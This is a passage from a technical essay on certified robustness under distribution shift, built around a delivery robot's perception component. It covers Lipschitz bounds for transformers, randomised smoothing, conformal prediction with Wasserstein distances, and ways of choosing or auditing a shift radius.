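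This ordering limits what any bound on pixels can do. The Wasserstein bounds need a sensitivity L, the most the score can change per unit of distance. A component that recognises the chain must lower its probability for "clear" from near 1 to near 0 over a distance of 7.3, so its L is at least 1/7.3, or about 0.14. With that L, the bound allows the sunshine to change a score by about 24, on a scale from 0 to 1. A W∞ ball large enough to include the sunny scenes therefore forces the robot to report every label. The component may handle sunshine well, but L is the steepest rate of change in any direction. The chain alone makes L too large for the bound to be useful, so calculating L more exactly cannot help.

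Text has the same problem. Adding "not" to an instruction changes it by only one word but reverses the correct response, while rewording the instruction completely can leave the correct response unchanged.

The model's answer can change over much shorter distances than the correct answer does. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the margin between an image classifier's top answer and the runner-up around a small photograph. For a ResNet-56, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network designed to have an L of 1, it falls slowly, and they can guarantee the same answer up to a distance of about 0.24. They also point out that such a guarantee establishes only that a prediction is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong about a picture stays wrong throughout the guaranteed neighbourhood.

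### The sensitivity of transformers

A pixel-based bound might still cover slight changes, such as sensor noise, if the engineers had a small proven value of L. The smallest valid L is called the Lipschitz constant. For a simple network, it is easy to find an upper bound on this constant by multiplying together the Lipschitz constants of the layers. If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, its constant is the largest singular value of that matrix.

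Most foundation models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (pieces of text or image patches) and represent each token by a vector. Their central operation, self-attention, replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights come from dot products between the vectors, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant when the vectors can be arbitrarily large.

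A case with three tokens shows why. Suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, s and −s, and the learned weights are all 1. The output for the first token is the average of the three numbers, which is 0. If the first token increases slightly, its output increases (1 + 2s²)/3 times as fast. That is about 6 times as fast for s = 3 and about 600 times for s = 30. The further apart the other tokens are, the more abruptly the average shifts towards one of them.

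In practice, the vectors cannot grow without limit, because pixel values have a maximum and normalisation layers in transformers rescale each token's vector to a limited size before attention. Kim and colleagues note that attention has a finite constant on a bounded set of inputs, although the constant depends on the size of that set. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) gives an upper bound on the constant that grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens, so an input with a hundred times as many tokens has a bound ten times as large.

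Stacking layers makes the Lipschitz bound enormous. A standard residual connection adds a block's output to its input, which can double the bound at every step even if the block itself has a constant of 1. Twelve doublings multiply the bound by 4,096. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to prevent this growth. They replaced the residual sums with weighted averages, scaled down the dot products in attention, removed the normalisation layers and capped the size of the weight matrices after every training step. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters this way to predict the next token of internet text.

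| Proven bound on L | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| 10^105 | 34.8% | 0.7 billion | 71 |
| 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |
| none (ordinary transformer) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10 lost nearly half of the ordinary transformer's accuracy, and the model that matched the transformer's accuracy had a proven bound of 10^264. By the robot's ramp formula from the previous section, a margin of 0.2 and about four percentage points of failures to spare allow a radius of at most 0.008/L. If the robot's score had an L of 10, that limit would be 0.0008. With an L of 10^264, it would be 8 × 10^−267, which is effectively zero.

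The trade-off was much milder for small networks. A simple image classifier with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of one with a bound of 7,618.8, and a transformer with two million parameters reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2. Newhouse and colleagues report that their bound grows rapidly with depth unless they hold the weight matrices to a norm of 1. The larger model did poorly under that restriction. They also measure distance between the token vectors inside the model, so even a small bound would not directly limit the effect of changing a word.

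### Proven bounds and observed behaviour

Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the proven bounds bear little relation to how the models behave. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation (a number computed inside the network) was 160 in the model with the bound of 10^264, far below the calculated worst case. The model with the much smaller bound of 10^110 had a higher maximum, 292. This evidence is indirect, because the size of activations is not a measure of the model's sensitivity. Castin and colleagues measured sensitivity itself in attention layers of BERT and of GPT-2, another early language model. On ordinary text it grew only as the fourth root of the number of tokens, so a hundred times as many tokens raised it about threefold instead of tenfold.

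The reply is probably correct about typical inputs, but it does not provide a certificate. If the engineers test a million pairs of pictures and record the largest ratio of score change to distance, they get a lower bound on L. The theorem requires an upper bound, because the ball contains distributions made up of the inputs the component handles worst. Castin and colleagues showed that worst-case sensitivity can exceed what is measured on typical inputs by constructing inputs for the same BERT and GPT-2 layers on which sensitivity did grow like √n. This difference matters more under open-ended shift, because measurements on familiar scenes are little guide to sensitivity around scenes that nobody has photographed.

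A more careful defence would be that weather is not adversarial. Brau and colleagues observe that small perturbations that can change a model's answer are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance. An engineer could use this to justify a typical value of L, much as Aolaritei and colleagues used k = 2 in their image tests. The guarantee would then cover only the distributions in the ball that arise without these rare perturbations. That restriction may be reasonable for rain, but it adds a second assumption about deployment, besides the radius, and this assumption fails if someone deliberately manipulates the scenes.

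A calculation meant to prove an upper bound can produce a lower bound instead. Programs often estimate a matrix's largest singular value with a method that approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a guaranteed distance that is too large. Brau and colleagues also describe flaws that other researchers found in the reference code of one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although changes within that distance could alter the model's answers.

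### Tighter bounds and smoothing

Research in 2026 has tightened some of the individual steps. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, derives an exact formula for softmax, the step that converts dot products into attention weights that sum to 1. The sensitivity depends on how evenly one can split the weights into two groups:

θ = 4 × the largest value of p(S) · (1 − p(S)) over all groups of tokens S,

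where p(S) is the total weight on the group. If some group holds exactly half the weight, θ has its maximum of 1. If one token holds 90%, θ is 0.36. One might expect training to lower θ, because attention becomes more concentrated as a model learns. In three models with 774 million parameters, the average of the largest weight per token rose from 0.010 to 0.174 during early training, yet θ stayed close to 1 for at least half of the sampled tokens in every layer. The worst-case value for softmax is therefore close to the actual one in much of these models, and little of the slack in the overall bound can come from there.

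Emadi's bound for a whole attention layer also does not depend on the number of tokens, n, because it measures the largest change in any single token instead of the total change over all of them. Converting the result back to ordinary Euclidean distance can introduce a factor of √n. Emadi also notes that the bound for one layer does not limit the sensitivity of the whole stack.

Small corrections to the constants have little effect on numbers of this size. A survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, gives softmax a constant of 1/2 under Euclidean distance, where earlier work had used 1. Halving the bound in each of a dozen layers would reduce 10^264 to about 10^260. Work on attention continues, for example in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable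 to those for convolutional networks, an older type of image model.

The largest networks with a small proven constant leave attention out. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and an L of 1, which replace attention with fixed shifts that pass information between neighbouring parts of the picture. On ImageNet, these classifiers certified up to eight percentage points more pictures at a distance of 1 than earlier networks of this kind. For comparison, brightening a 224-by-224-pixel picture by 0.1 moves it by about 39. The method also requires training a new network, so the robot's engineers cannot apply it to a pretrained vision-language model they have bought.

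Randomised smoothing does apply to such a model, because it treats the model as a black box. The engineers add random noise to many copies of a picture, run the component on each and take the majority answer. The resulting system has a known sensitivity that depends only on the noise level σ. If the top two answers receive shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the majority answer stays the same up to a distance of

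(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, this distance is 0.64. The robot must run the model many times per scene, the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, and the model has to give useful answers on noisy pictures. A distance of 0.64 is also small beside the 173 that separates a dull scene from a sunny one.

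### Embeddings

Engineers can try to correct the ordering of distances by comparing embeddings instead of raw inputs. Training encourages an encoder to give similar embeddings to pictures with similar content. With a good encoder, a scene's embedding changes only slightly when the sun comes out and changes more when a chain appears, so a ball of moderate size can include the sunny scene without including every possible scene with a chain.

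Embeddings can also simplify the search for L, because the engineers only need the sensitivity of the part of the component that comes after the encoder. If that part is a single matrix, L is its largest singular value. Embeddings help less with a vision-language model, where the part after the encoder includes a full language model with a stack of attention layers. A new version of the encoder also changes every distance, so the engineers have to measure again after each update.

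The main drawback of measuring distance on embeddings is that it ignores differences the encoder doesn't register, even when they cause errors. If a chain is too thin for the encoder to register, a pavement with the chain and the same pavement without it have the same embedding, so the distance between them is zero. The rest of the component receives only the embedding, so it must give both scenes the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

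None of the robot's calibration scenes had a chain, but 6% of its deployment scenes have one that the encoder misses. If those scenes otherwise resemble the calibration scenes, the calibration and deployment embeddings have the same distribution, so every distance between the two distributions is zero. A certificate based on that distance would leave the failure bound at 0.91%. But the robot answers "clear" on every scene with a chain, so its failure rate can reach 0.94 × 0.91% + 6%, or about 6.9%, which exceeds the 5% tolerance.

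The theorem does not apply here because it requires a finite L, and no finite L exists when the loss jumps from 0 to 1 over a distance of zero. The engineers can compute the sensitivity of the component's output, but the loss also depends on the correct answer, which the embedding may not determine.

Using a different encoder as the metric might expose some of these cases, since it may confuse different pairs of pictures than the component does. But the engineers would then also lose their bound on the output, because the component can answer two pictures differently even when the second encoder gives them the same embedding, and so a distance of zero. To prevent this, a metric must assign a nonzero distance to every pair of inputs that the component answers differently. The component's own encoder does this, and so do raw pixels, with the drawbacks already described. Monitors that compare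 embeddings while the robot is running also can't distinguish inputs that share an embedding.

Adding the correct label to each case would close the gap, because two scenes with the same embedding but different correct labels would then lie some distance apart. However, somebody would have to label the deployment scenes before the engineers could calculate the distance.

### Error scores

Once labels are available, the engineers can discard the pictures altogether and compare only the scores. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, describe this step as a pushforward. Take a distribution of cases, apply the score function s to each case, and look at the distribution of the results. Formally, if P is the distribution of cases, the pushforward P_V gives any range of scores A the probability

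P_V(A) = P(all cases whose score lies in A).

For the robot, this turns 1,000 labelled photographs into 1,000 scores between 0 and 1. The conversion loses no information relevant to coverage, because coverage depends only on the scores.

The distance between score distributions gives the tightest bounds of the three because it is not affected by changes that leave the errors the same. In the earlier example, where wet scenes became more common, total variation on the scenes gave a bound of 20.9%. The failure rate rises only from 0.40% to about 0.76%, so total variation on failures alone is 0.0036 and the bound is about 1.3%. Moving from Boston to Singapore also barely changed the errors in Long and colleagues' tests on recorded vehicle paths.

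Xu and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance for scores because total variation takes no account of where on the scale two distributions differ. Write b for the highest density that the calibration scores reach at any point. Then coverage can change by at most

√(2 · b · W₁(P_V, Q_V)),

where Q_V is the distribution of scores in deployment. The square root has a simple origin. To lower coverage by an amount g, a shift must push a share g of the scores over the threshold, and the cheapest ones to push lie just below it. Since the density there is at most b, these scores occupy an interval at least g/b wide and must move by g/(2b) on average. The total cost is at least g²/(2b), which cannot exceed W₁. With b = 2, an average movement of 0.01 could cost up to 20 percentage points of coverage, and a movement of 0.0001 up to two.

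They tested how well different distances track the loss of coverage on six datasets about aircraft noise, road traffic and the spread of disease. The Wasserstein distance had a rank correlation of between 0.57 and 0.90 with the average coverage error, which was higher than the correlation for total variation on five of the six datasets. The predictor was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the results support using the Wasserstein distance but are not direct evidence about foundation models.

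Xu and colleagues also separate two causes of a shift in the scores. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because the robot works later in the evening. In concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes, for example because the company decides that puddles now count as obstacles. The separation uses an artificial distribution in between, which takes the deployment inputs but scores them against the answers that were correct in calibration. Call it M. By the triangle inequality,

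W₁(P_V, Q_V) ≤ W₁(P_V, M) + W₁(M, Q_V).

The distance from P_V to M reflects only the new inputs, and the distance from M to Q_V only the new answers. Xu and colleagues bound each distance separately. The first is at most κ times the Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions, where κ is the sensitivity of the score to the input. For a transformer, this again raises the problem of proving a value for κ. The second is at most another constant times the distance between the old and new answers on the deployment inputs.

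Engineers can correct for covariate shift without deployment labels by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the deployment inputs. Reweighting can't correct for snow if the calibration data contains none. It also depends on good estimates of the weights, and on one of the traffic datasets it increased the distance between the scores. Concept shift doesn't show up in the inputs, so engineers can't measure it without new labels.

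Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the true score distributions are rarely available. Their method assumes that the deployment distribution is an unknown mixture of several sources for which labelled training data exist. Under that assumption, they trained predictors whose coverage missed its target by only 3.2 percentage points and whose prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. But a mixture of known sources cannot contain a new kind of input, so the assumption excludes open-ended shift.

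Without such an assumption, using a distance on error scores is circular, because calculating it requires scores from deployment, and each score requires a correct answer. If the engineers have 1,000 labelled deployment scenes, they can count the failures and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound directly, without a distance or radius. Using the distance can only loosen the result, because it replaces the observed failure rate with the worst one compatible with the distance.

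Engineers could declare a radius on the error scores instead of measuring it. But a total-variation radius of 0.04 on the scores allows the failure rate to rise by up to four percentage points, so an engineer who declares that radius has assumed the limit that the guarantee was supposed to establish.

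## Where the radius could come from

A guarantee for every distribution within a radius is useful only if someone can explain why the deployment distribution should lie within it. The methods described so far don't supply that explanation. All those that account for shift take the radius as an input, as Long and colleagues remark. Engineers could base the radius on sampling theory, variation within their own data, past deployments or expert judgement. These sources bound different things, some of which have nothing to do with deployment.

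### Sampling theory

Sampling theory gives the radius with the firmest mathematical support. Suppose the engineers draw n cases from the calibration distribution P and give each case a weight of 1/n. The result, the empirical distribution P̂, differs from P by chance. Fournier and Guillin proved in 2015 how large the Wasserstein distance between the two is likely to be, and Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, sets out the radius that follows. If each case consists of d numbers, with d above 2, and extreme values are rare enough, then with probability at least 1 − β

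W₁(P, P̂) ≤ (log(c₁/β) / (c₂ · n))^(1/d),

once n is large enough to bring the right-hand side below 1. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on how rare extreme values are. Malik, Kargin and Hassibi (2026), in *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering*, use a version for a related distance that also shrinks like n^(−1/d).

The exponent reflects how many cases it takes to cover a high-dimensional space. It takes roughly (1/h)^d cases to have one within distance h of every point in a d-dimensional cube, so n cases achieve an h of about n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, a million cases cut the radius to about a quarter of its initial value. In 1,000 dimensions, about the length of many image embeddings, they shrink it by only about 1.4%, because 1,000,000^(−1/1,000) is about 0.986. Halving it would take 2^1,000 cases, or about 10^301. The robot's raw pictures have three million dimensions. Photographs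 fill only a small part of that space, so the actual distance may shrink faster, but Guo notes that the formula does not account for the shape of the data at hand.

Other theorems avoid this dependence on dimension. The review *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a radius proportional to 1/√n is enough for linear models, and that Gao obtained dimension-free guarantees in 2023. One way to get such results is to require only that the ball contain some distribution that leads to the same choice of model as P would, even if the ball doesn't contain P itself.

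However, most of these guarantees need a radius that shrinks to zero as n grows. Li and colleagues object that the method therefore protects against overfitting but not against substantial shifts. With unlimited calibration data, the robot's engineers would know P exactly and the sampling radius would be zero, but the calibration distribution would still contain no snow. Adding a sampling radius would also count sampling error twice, because the engineers already allowed for it when they replaced the observed failure rate of 0.40% with the Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.91%.

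### Why calibration data cannot bound a future shift

A cleverer calculation on the same 1,000 scenes could not solve the problem. Suppose a rule takes the calibration sample and returns a radius in total variation. For every possible deployment distribution Q, the rule is meant to return a radius large enough to include Q with probability at least 95%.

In one possible future, nothing changes, so Q = P. In another, every scene is of a kind that has zero probability under P, so the total variation between P and Q is 1. The engineers draw their sample from P before deployment, so the sample has the same distribution in both futures, and the rule returns any given radius with the same probability. To meet its condition when every scene is new, the rule must return a radius of 1 at least 95% of the time. It therefore returns 1 at least that often when nothing changes too, and with that radius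 the bound on the robot's failure rate is 100%.

The argument also works for milder changes. If the rule has to allow for snow in 20% of scenes, it must return at least 0.20 with 95% probability, even for a robot that will never see snow. The argument does not depend on the sample size, so more calibration data would not help. Li and colleagues cite a similar result for learning, rather than certification, by Sutter and others (2021), who found that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without information about the shift beyond the training sample.

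A sample from deployment would help, because it depends on Q. But photographs from October are evidence about October's distribution, and the same argument applies to January's. Total variation between distributions of photographs is also very hard to estimate from samples, because two finite samples normally have no photograph in common, even if they come from the same distribution.

A valid radius below the maximum therefore needs an assumption that connects the future to the past, in addition to data.

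### Groups within the existing data

One such assumption is that future shifts will resemble differences already present in the calibration set. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) use it in *Robust Validation* to estimate a radius for balls built from divergences such as Kullback–Leibler. They reason that future data could well differ from the calibration set as much as parts of that set differ from the whole. If coverage holds within every sizeable group of existing cases, it also holds for any new mixture of those groups.

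Their procedure looks for groups with poor coverage:

1. Describe each input by a list of numbers, such as its embedding, and draw random directions in that space from a distribution that represents plausible shifts.
2. For each direction, consider all the slabs, meaning sets of cases between two parallel planes, that hold at least a chosen share of the calibration cases, such as 10%.
3. Find the lowest score threshold at which even the worst slab has the target coverage, for all but a small share of the directions.
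4. Convert this threshold into a radius, namely the largest one for which the robust threshold is no higher.

A faster version replaces the random directions with a single one. It uses half of the data to fit a linear regression of the scores on the inputs, which gives the direction in which scores rise most steeply. It then uses the other half to set the threshold.

Suppose the robot's worst slab consists of wet scenes at dusk, and that 95% coverage there requires a threshold of 0.8, the 972nd smallest of the 1,000 scores, instead of 0.7. The matching Kullback–Leibler radius is the smallest divergence that can lower coverage from 97.2% to 95%:

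0.95 · log(0.95/0.972) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.028) ≈ 0.007.

A radius of 0.007 is far smaller than the shift that motivated it. If the robot worked only in scenes from that slab, which holds a tenth of the calibration cases, the divergence would be log(10), or about 2.3. Coverage would still hold there, apart from sampling error, because the engineers checked that slab directly. For a group that the search did not cover, the radius guarantees coverage only while the group's share rises from 10% to about 14%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the choice of groups rather than the radius.

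Cauchois and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the procedure reaches the intended coverage on the slabs it searches. They also show that coverage falls gradually if the true divergence exceeds the radius. In the example, a true divergence of 0.05, seven times the radius, would lower the guaranteed coverage to about 90.6%. They call the estimate itself "well-motivated, but still heuristic".

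The procedure cannot account for snow, because every slab consists of calibration cases. The search also keeps the correct answer for each input fixed, so it would not cover the change if the company decided to count puddles as obstacles. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the method for not distinguishing changes in the inputs from changes in the answers, and proposes treating them separately to get more efficient prediction sets.

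### Radii learned from earlier tasks

Data from one season contain only modest shifts, but a company that has launched its robot in many cities has a record of larger ones. Suppose its engineers measured the distance between calibration and deployment data at each of 19 earlier launches. If the next launch is exchangeable with those 19, the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction applies to whole launches, so its distance has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the earlier ones. The largest past distance is then a valid radius with at least 95% probability. Raising that probability to 99% requires 99 earlier launches.

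The method still assumes exchangeability, but between launches rather than scenes. That assumption fails if the company started with the easiest cities. As with distances on error scores, labels also make the radius somewhat redundant, because engineers with labelled scenes from 19 launches could rank the failure rates directly.

Researchers have measured some past shifts for image classifiers. Cauchois and colleagues cite a study in which Recht and others built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and error rates still rose by 50% to 100%. A doubling would take the robot's 0.91% to about 1.8%, well within its tolerance. However, Recht's team was trying to avoid a shift, so their results are a better guide to the smallest change an engineer should expect than to the largest.

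Several methods from 2026 learn the radius from earlier tasks. In Guo's version, one model predicts the distribution at the centre of the ball, and another predicts the radius from features such as sample size and recent volatility. The ball has to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability. The smallest radius that achieves this in every situation is the corresponding quantile, given the features, of the distance between the predicted and true distributions. That quantile is unknown, so Guo corrects the learned radius by split conformal calibration on held-out tasks. The resulting guarantee holds on average over situations and requires them to be exchangeable. In experiments on inventory and investment problems, calibration was reliable under controlled conditions, but the learned radii did not consistently turn out smaller or lead to better decisions.

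*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) applies a similar idea to daily investment in 20 large American companies. A transformer forecasts the next day's returns, and a second network learns a radius that should exceed the forecast error on 90% of days. This is a weaker aim than containing the true distribution, because it concerns only one outcome per day. The radius exceeded the error on only 75.5% of 515 later trading days. Guo attributes the shortfall to a trade-off with good investment results and small radii, which the model's training and selection also rewarded. But coverage stayed at about 75% when Guo removed either the fine-tuning for investment results or the penalty on large radii, so market changes between the calibration and test periods may also have contributed.

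Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use past errors to change the shape of the ball. For a fixed forecasting model, they record the probability level at which each actual outcome fell in its forecast. If the forecasts are right, these levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many lie near 1, the model underestimates high outcomes, and the method moves every distribution in the ball upwards. This led to better decisions in tests on synthetic data and power outages. The theory assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, and the valid radius shrinks to zero as the estimate of the correction improves. Like the radii from sampling theory, this radius covers estimation error but not a new deployment distribution.

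All three methods also depend on a long series of similar tasks whose outcomes become known. Stock returns become known every day, but the robot usually gets no signal that it missed a chain across the pavement unless it hits the chain or someone checks the picture.

### What happens when the radius is too small

In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) test what happens when the true shift exceeds the assumed radius. They study whether a causal conclusion from one population applies to another, such as whether a therapy that works in city hospitals will work in a rural region. From a causal model of the source population, they compute an interval that contains the true effect in every target population within the radius. They give a general interval for many kinds of question and a narrower one for questions about averages.

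One study used a six-variable model of lung cancer to create 100 artificial target populations with a shift of size 0.5, and compared three assumed radii. In this study, an interval is vacuous if it is more than ten times as wide as the typical size of the quantity it describes.

| Assumed radius | Narrow interval | General interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | contains the true value for 30% of targets | contains the true value, but 8 to 17 times as wide as the narrow one |
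| 0.5 | contains the true value for all targets | vacuous |
| 1.0 | vacuous | vacuous |

An engineer using the narrow interval would have had little room for error in choosing the radius, because the interval missed the true value for most targets at a radius of 0.2 and was useless at 1.0. In a simpler three-variable model, the narrow interval at 0.2 contained the true value for 61% of targets on one question and 89% on another.

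The theorem applies only within the radius, so these failures do not contradict it. Felekis and colleagues regard the missed targets as a useful warning that the user declared too little uncertainty. But only someone who knows the true value can see that the interval missed it, and that person would not need the interval. The tests show that a guarantee can fail badly under a shift only two and a half times the assumed one. Their percentages do not carry over to vision-language models, because the tested models were linear and had at most six variables.

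### Tuning the radius on validation data

Engineers often choose the radius by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best results on a validation set. If they then calibrate on fresh data, the theorem for a fixed radius still holds, but they no longer have a reason to believe that the deployment distribution lies within that radius. A radius that works on validation pictures from another city is evidence about the shift to that city. Guo's paper on investment makes the same point about markets, where a radius tuned for average validation loss can fail when conditions change.

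Good results also do little to determine the radius. In that paper, a fixed radius of 35.4, chosen on validation data, produced an annual return of 27.5%, while learned radii averaging 24.3 produced 26.3% with the same forecasts. An investor might reasonably accept either return, but the results don't show which ball contained the true distribution.

Felekis and colleagues give an example in which tuning chose the wrong radius. They used data from streams around Portland, Oregon, to estimate how tree cover affects the oxygen in the water, then applied the result to Fanno Creek, where they had ordinary observations but no experiments. For each candidate radius, they used the source data to predict the creek's observations, and they selected the radius with the closest match. The match got steadily worse as the radius grew, so the procedure selected 0.2, the smallest value in the grid, although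 the actual distance was 1.165. At a radius of 0.2, the narrow interval missed the true value for all four levels of tree cover. It didn't contain all four true values until the radius reached 2, the first value in the grid above the actual distance.

The same procedure worked on a synthetic example in which the researchers also supplied the correct direction of the shift. They conclude that the procedure is a useful heuristic but can mislead. If the target cannot be observed at all, they advise setting the radius from domain knowledge alone.

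### Expert judgement and convention

Many papers simply assume a radius. Malik and colleagues, for example, assume that the true distribution lies in the ball. Cauchois and colleagues call choosing a divergence and radius "a longstanding problem".

The best defence of a declared radius is that nobody can avoid making an assumption about shift. Engineers who test the robot, report a failure rate of 0.91% and deploy it have either assumed a radius of zero or relied on a safety margin without working out what it covers. Writing the assumption down lets other people dispute it before deployment and audit it afterwards.

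For instance, the engineers could declare that at most 3% of the scenes in a year will be of kinds absent from the calibration set. They might reason that the city has snow on eight days a year and street festivals on two, together 2.7% of the year. A reviewer could reply that recent winters had twelve snowy days, or that the list omits the rental scooters that arrived in spring. After a year, an auditor could draw 1,000 scenes at random from the robot's logs and count the unfamiliar ones. If 20 were unfamiliar, the one-sided 95% upper bound on their share would be about 2.9%, below the declared 3%. The auditor only has to judge whether each scene is of a familiar kind, which takes less work than labelling every obstacle and checking the robot's answers.

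People doing this audit will notice snow but may miss a change in image compression that affects the model. The audit also describes the past year, so continuing to rely on the declaration assumes that the next year will be similar. And a 3% limit on new inputs gives a total-variation radius of 0.03 only if the familiar scenes keep their old proportions, so the engineers would have to account for a wetter year separately.

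Experts can often describe a possible shift in more detail than a single number. Felekis and colleagues recommend matching the ambiguity set to the form of that knowledge, with a separate limit for each part of the system that might change, and an expected direction if there is one. They also tested wrong expectations in an example where the true shift was 0.5 and the radius was 0.2. Declaring an expected shift of −0.5 or 1.0 still gave intervals that contained the true value, because a larger declared shift widens the interval. Declaring no expected shift gave an interval that excluded the true value on one of two questions.

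A radius set by convention, such as 0.05 for every perception component, is less connected to any particular deployment, since it would be the same for a robot in Oslo and a robot in Lisbon. But it prevents developers from each picking a radius at which their own component happens to pass, so customers can compare products on equal terms.

### The breakdown radius

Engineers can also start from the tolerated failure rate and solve for the radius, which is then called the breakdown radius. They can compute it without forecasting the shift.

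The robot's contract tolerates a 5% failure rate, and the calibrated rate is 0.91%. If new scenes replace a random share s of the old ones and the component fails on all of them, the failure rate is 0.91% · (1 − s) + s, which reaches 5% at s = 4.1%. Any new kind of input that makes up more than about 4% of deployment can therefore break the contract. For a robot that works equally on every day of the year, that is 15 days of snow. The robot could mislabel obstacles in every scene on those 15 days and still meet the contract on average over the year, but it would break a weekly contract in the first snowy week.

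The component may do better than this on new inputs. If it fails on a share g of them, with g above 5%, the largest share of new inputs that the contract can absorb is

(5% − 0.91%) / (g − 0.91%).

This is 8.3% if the component fails on half of the new inputs and 45% if it fails on a tenth of them. If it fails on no more than 5% of them, new inputs can't break the contract however common they are.

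The formulas from earlier give a breakdown radius for each distance. The table compares these with the size of the two example shifts.

| Distance | Robot's breakdown radius | Wet scenes rise from 10% to 30% | 1% of scenes have snow, unseen in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.041 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Hellinger | 0.092 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.045 | 0.15 | infinite |
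| Chi-squared | 0.19 | 0.44 | infinite |

The wet-pavement shift exceeds all four breakdown radii, although the robot's failure rate would stay well below 5%. Beyond the breakdown radius, some distribution would violate the contract, but the distribution the robot encounters may not.

Statisticians have developed this inverse use into measures of stability. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, ask how much the data distribution would have to change to move an estimate, such as the average effect of a treatment, to zero. Their measure is

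s = exp(−r*),

where r* is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that achieves this. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that a slight shift is enough. To apply it to the robot, take the failure rate minus 5% as the estimate. Then r* is the breakdown radius of 0.045, and s is 0.956, which indicates a fragile result.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define directional versions of the s-value, in which only the distribution of a chosen variable changes and everything else keeps its relationship to that variable. In the earlier example, the robot failed on 2% of wet scenes and 0.22% of dry ones. If those rates are correct, even a year of constant rain would raise the failure rate only to 2%, so no change in wetness alone can break the contract. This explains much of the gap between the overall s-value and the harmless wet-pavement shift. The engineers would need more data before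 relying on the directional result, because two failures in 100 wet scenes are compatible with a true rate of up to 6.2%.

Like any measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the s-value does not account for new kinds of input. A component that never fails on the calibration distribution would therefore get 0, the most stable result possible, however badly it did in conditions missing from that distribution, such as snow. Namkoong, Blanchet and others have studied related measures of stability, also based on the smallest change in the data that pushes performance past a chosen limit. Blanchet and his co-authors use a transport distance, which can include changes to the cases themselves as well as to their proportions.

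A similar inversion can guide the choice of a model. In robust satisficing, which Li and colleagues compare with distributionally robust optimisation, the user specifies an acceptable average loss τ instead of a radius. The method then looks for the model with the smallest k for which

average loss under Q ≤ τ + k · W₁(P, Q) for every Q.

If the system tolerates an average loss of ε, the breakdown radius is at least (ε − τ)/k, so the method maximises this lower bound for the chosen τ. Li and colleagues find that ordinary robust optimisation does better than satisficing when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Satisficing can do better when the user knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

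None of these measures gives the probability of a shift as large as the breakdown radius. The engineers compute the radius from the calibration results and the tolerance, so it is the same for a city with five snowy days a year and a city with forty. In the milder city, about 1.4% of scenes would be snowy, and the contract would hold even if the component failed on every snowy scene. In the other city, 11% would be snowy, and the contract would hold only if the component failed on fewer than about 38% of those scenes. The engineers can't estimate the failure rate on snowy scenes from the calibration set because it contains none.

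## How foundation-model components behave when their inputs shift

A defender of the delivery robot's guarantee could argue that broad pretraining has made most deployment scenes, including snowy ones, familiar to the robot's vision-language model. If so, the failure rate on new inputs (g in the previous section) might stay below 5%, in which case new inputs could not break the contract.

Researchers have tested this argument by changing the inputs of large pretrained models and counting the failures. Early studies used image classifiers, and more recent ones use robot arms, mostly in simulation.

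### Effective robustness and CLIP

Much of the evidence for the argument comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million images and their accompanying web text. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class, so it needs no further training for a new set of classes. On ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set from Recht's team, CLIP lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy, while most classifiers trained on ImageNet lost about 12.

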